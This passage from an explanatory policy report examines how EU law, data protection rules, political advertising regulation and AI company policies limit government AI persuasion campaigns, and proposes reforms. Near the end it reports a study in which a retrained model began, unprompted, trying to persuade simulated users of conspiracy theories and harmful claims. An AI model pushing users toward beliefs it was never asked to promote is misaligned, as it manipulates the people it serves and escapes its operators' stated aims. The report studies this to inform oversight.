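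The chatbot that doesn't tell teenagers about the side effect is a harder case. With the figures used earlier, vaccinating a million teenagers would put 110 in hospital instead of 100. The ten extra hospital stays would be serious for those teenagers but rare across the group. The guidelines take into account severity, scale, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected, and these factors conflict here. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and partly subjective.

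The Act also does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it, so a contractor who runs fake accounts abroad for an army is exempt too. It covers systems that also serve a civilian purpose. The EU's Court of Justice ties national security to protecting the essential functions of the state, for instance against terrorism, and has ruled that road safety and the running of the courts fall outside it. A government would struggle to exempt a vaccine chatbot on security grounds, but it would have a better argument for a campaign against foreign disinformation.

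Each member state appoints the authorities that enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each state also decides whether, and to what extent, these authorities may fine its own public bodies, so a government can exempt them from fines even though it can't repeal the ban. In cross-border cases, the European Commission can make the final decision instead of the government concerned.

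The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The European Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the highest fines in the Act.

The Act's separate transparency rules do more about the chatbot and the false neighbours. They have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. Older systems had until 2 December to start marking the content they generate, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that this delay did not cover the duties to tell people they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes. A ministry's chatbot must identify itself in the EU, as in Britain, but in the EU an authority outside the ministry can act if it doesn't. AI neighbours that chat with residents without saying what they are would break the rule. However, an account could admit to being an AI without revealing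 that a ministry runs it, and these duties don't require a chatbot to reveal its aim.

### Data protection

The strongest legal objection to the profiled vaccine messages probably comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It binds public bodies, and an independent authority in each country enforces it. It requires organisations to use personal data fairly, which rules out misleading uses and uses people would not expect. Few patients would expect a ministry to use their records to work out whether fear or family duty is more likely to persuade them.

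The fairness rule applies only narrowly to nudges. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats nudging as a breach of fairness. But the Board's concern is with designs that lead people into choices that weaken the protection of their own data, so it does not extend to a nudge towards a vaccination appointment.

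The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that profiling people for political messages could have a significant effect on them without causing the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. Data protection law might then apply to a campaign that the ban does not cover.

The main gap is that public bodies often don't need consent to process personal data. They may process it when they need it for a public-interest task that the law gives them. A ministry can't give itself such a task, but a government with a majority in parliament can usually pass a law that creates one, though the courts may find that the law goes too far.

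### Political advertising

The strictest limits on targeting are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024). It took full effect on 10 October 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). Anyone who uses personal data to target an online political advert must have collected the data from the person concerned and have their explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. Advertisers may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, or target people they know to be at least a year below voting age.

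Each advert must have a label that names its sponsor and a notice that gives its cost and the source of the money. Anyone who uses personal data to target the advert must also disclose which groups they chose, their aims and whether they used AI.

These rules cover only some government messages. Members of a government count as political actors, so adverts on their behalf are normally political. Official information from a public authority is exempt, even when a minister delivers it, unless the message is "liable and designed to influence" an election, how people vote or a legislative or regulatory process. To decide, authorities consider the message's wording, sponsor, audience and timing, among other things. They may not infer from its effect alone that it was designed to influence, so a minister does not break the rules just by winning votes with an ordinary announcement.

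A flu reminder is clearly exempt. The advert that credits the minister a few weeks before an election is probably covered because of its sponsor and timing. The rules also apply outside elections. A campaign like the EPA's clean water effort, run during a dispute over a proposed rule, could count as political advertising in the EU, although an agency may still explain its policy choices. Sponsors have to declare whether an advert is political, so the ministry is the first to judge its own message. In October 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on identifying political adverts.

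National data protection authorities supervise the targeting rules, and member states appoint other authorities to supervise the rest. Member states can neither weaken the transparency rules nor add stricter ones, because the regulation sets a single standard for the whole EU.

The regulation also restricts foreign governments. In the three months before an election or referendum, companies may not sell political advertising about it to sponsors from outside the EU, except residents who can vote in it. This stops a foreign ministry from openly buying adverts. It does little about fake accounts, because the transparency rules don't cover unpaid user posts.

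### Company rules and account bans

AI companies set rules for how customers may use their models and enforce them by closing accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the covert operations described earlier. Under EU law, the European Commission expects developers to exclude banned practices in their terms of use, build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and act when they learn that a customer is breaking the rules.

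A ban works only if the company can see what its customers are doing, and it may not be able to see what a government customer does. Assist runs on an Anthropic model hosted by Amazon, and according to the Cabinet Office record, Anthropic never receives Assist's data. This sensibly protects government documents, but it also means that the monitoring that exposed the Malaysian and Kenyan campaigns could not detect a misleading campaign that officials had drafted with Assist.

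Companies also choose which actors to look for. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI described its task as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from using AI to coerce critics, watch communities or interfere covertly in democracies. An elected government that openly runs a one-sided chatbot for its own citizens falls outside that description.

The larger limit, already visible in the agent campaigns, is that a state can run an open-weight (freely downloadable) model itself. Retraining such a model takes little equipment. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor in runs of up to four hours. The AI Act's ban on manipulative practices still applies to developers who release systems openly, but they can't recall copies that a foreign intelligence service has already changed.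 A company's rules therefore bind a government only while it chooses to remain a customer.

### Reforms

Several reforms would extend to government persuasion a rule that already exists for something narrower.

| Reform | Closest existing rule | Where that rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Public archive of messages | EU repository of online political adverts | Exempts most official information |
| Disclosure of a chatbot's aim | EU duty to disclose targeting goals | Covers political adverts that use personal data |
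| Independent audit | GAO reviews of US agency spending | GAO can report a violation but not punish it |
| Separate service and campaign data | EU consent rule for political targeting | Covers online political adverts |
| Pre-election quiet period | National bans on political advertising before a vote | Each country sets its own |
| Ban on fake personas | US ban on covert propaganda | Doesn't protect foreign audiences |

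Collier and colleagues, who traced the British adverts, recommended a public register of campaigns and their targeting. An archive of every message would go further, and is feasible for adverts. Under the EU's political advertising rules, smaller online publishers have 72 hours to place each advert in a public repository. Archiving chatbot conversations is harder. If 200,000 people used the ministry's chatbot for seven exchanges each, the archive would hold 1.4 million replies, many of them about people's health. The ministry could instead publish the chatbot's instructions, what its training rewarded and the date of each change, and give an outside body a random sample of replies with names removed. The archive also needs an independent keeper. Researchers could study the British adverts because Meta ran the library, and a department that ran its own archive could leave out messages that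 embarrassed it.

The European Commission offers some support for disclosing the aim. It describes explaining a system's objectives as part of what makes influence persuasion rather than manipulation. The halved effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests why disclosure would help and why ministries may resist it. If each ministry could decide whether to disclose, those with the most persuasive chatbots would have the most to lose by doing so.

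Even a sincere notice of a chatbot's aim may be incomplete. Chang and colleagues retrained their model on about a thousand arguments for uncontroversial positions, after removing the deceptive ones. They then tested it on simulated users who doubted various claims, without telling it to persuade anyone. The share of first replies that tried to persuade the user rose from 23 to 59 per cent on conspiracy theories and from 0 to 4 per cent on plainly harmful claims. The study did not measure whether these attempts worked, and it used a small model, so a ministry's system may behave better. But a health department that trained its chatbot on good arguments for vaccination could honestly disclose that aim and still not know what else the chatbot was arguing for.

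Somebody outside the ministry therefore needs to test the system. GAO, which works for Congress, is a useful precedent, though the EPA never accepted its Thunderclap finding. An auditor of AI campaigns would need to see the system's instructions, training goals and logs, and to query the system directly. The British panel that assessed Assist examined privacy and reliability in detail, and an outside panel could also test how the messages affect readers. An auditor is best protected when it reports to parliament, though less so where the governing party controls parliament and sets the auditor's budget.

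Keeping departments' data separate would stop a benefits department from using claimants' details to find an audience for an unrelated campaign. A blanket ban would also stop a health service from using patients' ages to invite older people for a flu jab, so a better rule would let a service contact people about the purpose for which it collected their data and forbid other uses. Deleting data would protect people for longer than separating it, because a new government can't recover destroyed files even if it has the majority to repeal the rules on access.

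Quiet periods avoid the difficult judgement of whether a particular advert is manipulative. A ban on paid government adverts for the six weeks before a national vote, for example, would have covered all the television adverts praising President Trump. The ban would need exceptions for emergencies such as outbreaks and floods. An independent election authority would be better placed than a minister to grant them, because a minister could use that power to suspend the ban.

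Chatbots complicate this because people need public services right up to polling day. The sensible equivalent is to freeze a chatbot's instructions, except for urgent corrections that the ministry publishes. Under a six-week freeze, the US government would have had to publish the change that stopped America.gov from confirming the 2020 election result, and justify it as urgent.

A ban on fake personas has the widest support in principle. Yadav and colleagues would require openness about origins everywhere, and the American ban on covert propaganda binds federal agencies at home. But Congress attaches that ban to spending laws, so a later Congress could drop it. Governments that run covert accounts abroad have little reason to accept a ban that protects foreign readers, and the AI Act exempts their military work.

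Enforcing such a ban would require someone to discover the accounts. An AI company may find them if they run on its models, and a platform may detect them by their behaviour, but a state that uses its own model and operates the accounts patiently can make both less likely.
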